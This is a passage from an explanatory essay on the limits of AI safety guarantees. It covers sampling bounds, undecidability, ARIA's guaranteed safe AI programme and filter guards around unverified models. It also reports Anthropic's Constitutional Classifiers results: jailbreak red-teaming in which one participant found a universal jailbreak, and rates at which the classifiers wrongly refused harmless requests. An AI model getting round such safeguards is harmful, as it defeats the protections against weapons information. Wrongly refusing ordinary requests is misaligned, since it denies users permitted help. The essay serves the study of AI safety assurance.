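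Randomness is another obstacle, because a language model normally assigns every token a probability above zero and picks one at random. In exact arithmetic, every possible answer within the length limit, including harmful ones, therefore has a positive probability. If each token in a 50-token answer has a probability of one in a million, the whole answer has a probability of 10^-300, which is negligible but not zero. A claim of zero violations can be true only if the software removes unlikely tokens, always picks the most likely one, or filters the answers.

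Nazeri and colleagues therefore ask how likely a harmful answer is, using the same statistics that apply to any other test record. If 1,000 random answers to a prompt are all harmless, the probability of a harmful one is at most 0.53%, at 99% confidence. This result applies only to one prompt and one setting. In their example, a model gave no harmful answers in the sample at one level of randomness, but four to the same prompt at a higher level.

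### Does undecidability rule out a guarantee?

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer every case of it correctly. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

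The proof is short for a property such as "never prints the forbidden message". Take any program M and build a new one that runs M without showing its output and then prints the message. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Much verification is still possible. The theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but a sound verifier may return "unknown". Engineers can also choose a program that is easy to prove safe instead of verifying arbitrary ones.

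A fixed language model with limits on prompt and answer length has finitely many possible prompts and answers. If it always picks the most likely token, trying every prompt will determine whether it ever produces a forbidden string. The problem is therefore decidable, but this algorithm is useless in practice because a limit of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^500,000 prompts. Exact methods that verify a ReLU network over a region of real-valued inputs by splitting neurons into active and inactive cases also always finish eventually.

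The problem becomes undecidable again if the text can be arbitrarily long. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites *Softmax transformers are Turing-complete*, by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation if it has unlimited memory and time, but no deployed model has either.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues from Rice's theorem and related results that no algorithm can certify a highly capable general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". This result does not exclude sound verifiers, because a verifier can be sound without being complete or fast. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though possibly far too hard to compute.

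No algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites itself and every method of rewriting, whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

That conclusion does not follow for each individual system. Suppose a program may rewrite itself in any way, but all its output passes through a filter that it cannot alter and that deletes the symbol "#". The program can keep changing forever and can still compute anything, since it can write its results without that symbol. Yet it is easy to prove that "#" will never appear. A gate that accepts only changes with a valid safety proof works in a similar way, with safety as the invariant. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such arrangements but describes them as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. They do sacrifice something,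 because the filter or gate will also block some harmless things. How much is lost depends on the system, and the theorem does not determine it.

The paper also overstates the contrast with narrow AI when it says that for narrow systems "tractable universal certification is possible". Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for tasks as narrow as advising pilots. Both kinds of system are hard to verify in practice because of the amount of computation required, and language models also lack a specification to verify against.

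### What learned safety classifiers achieve

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic described two classifiers that guard its language model Claude. One checks prompts and the other checks answers as the model writes them. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The main target was information that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

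The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24% more computation.

Participants also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the system without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that defeats the protection for a whole range of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to a public trial of about 3,700 hours. Four participants passed all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

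The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computation. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts.

The 4.4% is an estimate of the false-accept rate for one collection of synthetic attacks. With 10,000 prompts, random sampling error is only about 0.4 percentage points either way, but the estimate does not apply to other kinds of attack, and a real attacker can learn from each refusal and try again. The hours of testing are evidence of how much effort an attack takes, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because the attempts are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. One success shows that the false-accept rate is not zero for every attacker, as expected of a gate trained on finitely many examples.

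The refusal rates are easier to interpret because Anthropic measured them on real traffic. If all the refused requests were harmless, a service with 10 million requests a day would wrongly refuse about 38,000 a day at a rate of 0.38%, and about 5,000 at 0.05%. The rates apply only while users keep making similar requests.

Dalrymple (2024) adds in *Safeguarded AI* that users can build a language model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than any test can cover.

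### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want quantitative guarantees in place of test results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an approach with three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

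The world model is needed because harm happens outside the network. A specification that mentions only inputs and outputs can express local robustness, but not that a power grid stays up. The Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed for ARIA, a British government research agency, aims for guarantees of the form

for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p,

where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. This is much stronger than a test result because it covers every starting condition in the family. But unless p is zero, it allows some violations.

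The programme tries to verify a separate network trained for one task, rather than a general language model. This network is the system that finally acts, and it is trained in a way that makes it easier to verify. Dalrymple's examples of tasks include balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. Advanced models help to write the world model, which people audit, and to search for proofs. A formally verified checker checks the proofs, so they need not come from a reliable model.

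A revision of the plan weakened the mathematical standard by admitting methods that estimate probabilities with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided they include adversarial training. Such estimates approach the right answer as computation increases, but they may still be wrong after any finite amount of it, so these methods are not sound in the sense that verifiers are.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They argue that eliminating faults in advance in safety engineering requires a thorough understanding of how a component works and of its environment. They consider this infeasible at present for systems that learn from examples.

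They also describe a type of accident that is hard for any world model to capture. In complex systems, components can all work as specified and still cause a disaster through an interaction nobody foresaw, often because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Language makes this worse, because an AI system that can talk to people becomes involved in far more of their activities. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Jatho and colleagues of two machine-learning systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for recognising faces in criminal justice. When the researchers included the surrounding organisations in the analysis, they found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

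Dalrymple anticipates the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, and proposes building tools that let experts on power grids or epidemics model their own fields and connect the models. The models need not predict events exactly. They can combine probabilities with ranges that have no probabilities assigned, such as "demand will be between 20 and 50 gigawatts". A proof then covers every value in the range.

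This is over-approximation applied to the world, and it has the same drawback, which is that wider ranges make the proof more likely to fail. It is a good reply where physics or engineering limits what can happen. We still need to know that the real world stays inside the model, and no proof about the model can establish that. Engineers have equations and decades of measurements to support that assumption for a power grid. For a chatbot, the world model would have to describe what millions of people might do with its answers, and nobody has proposed a credible way to write one.

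Economic objections are harder to answer by argument alone. Critics may say that certified systems would perform too poorly to compete, or that companies would buy uncertified ones instead. The programme aims to respond by building a demonstration that outperforms existing operations in at least one narrow field, then getting an organisation to use it.

### A proved filter around an unproved model

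Bloomfield and Rushby instead favour guarding the AI system with a simpler, well-understood component that overrides it when necessary. The guard can provide strong assurance for the whole system even if engineers assume very little about the AI.

Suppose a company lets a language model order supplies. A small program controls the bank account and makes a payment only if the recipient is on a fixed list and the day's total, including the new payment, is no more than £1,000. The total starts at zero and no accepted payment can take it above the limit, so it never exceeds £1,000. This is true for every prompt and every set of weights, including weights an attacker has trained, so nobody has to verify the model.

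The proof assumes that the model has no other way to reach the bank account and cannot change the program or the list. The program must also handle one payment at a time, and the proof must cover this. Otherwise, if two payments of £600 arrive together, the program could check both against a total of zero, accept both and spend £1,200.

The guarantee covers only what the rule states. The model can still spend £900 on goods nobody needs, and the filter will reject a legitimate bill for £1,100. The approach works because "the total paid today" has an exact meaning, which "a harmful answer" lacks. It suits payments, file access, machine movements and other actions that a program can check completely, but is much less suited to free text.

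Many guards also need information that only another neural network can provide. A rule that makes a car brake for pedestrians is easy to prove correct, but it does nothing if the car's vision system misses the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many physical systems are difficult to guard without AI perception. They suggest using several different detectors and layers of guards, with conventionally engineered components in the last layer. This makes a failure less likely, but the detectors' error rates still have to come from tests.
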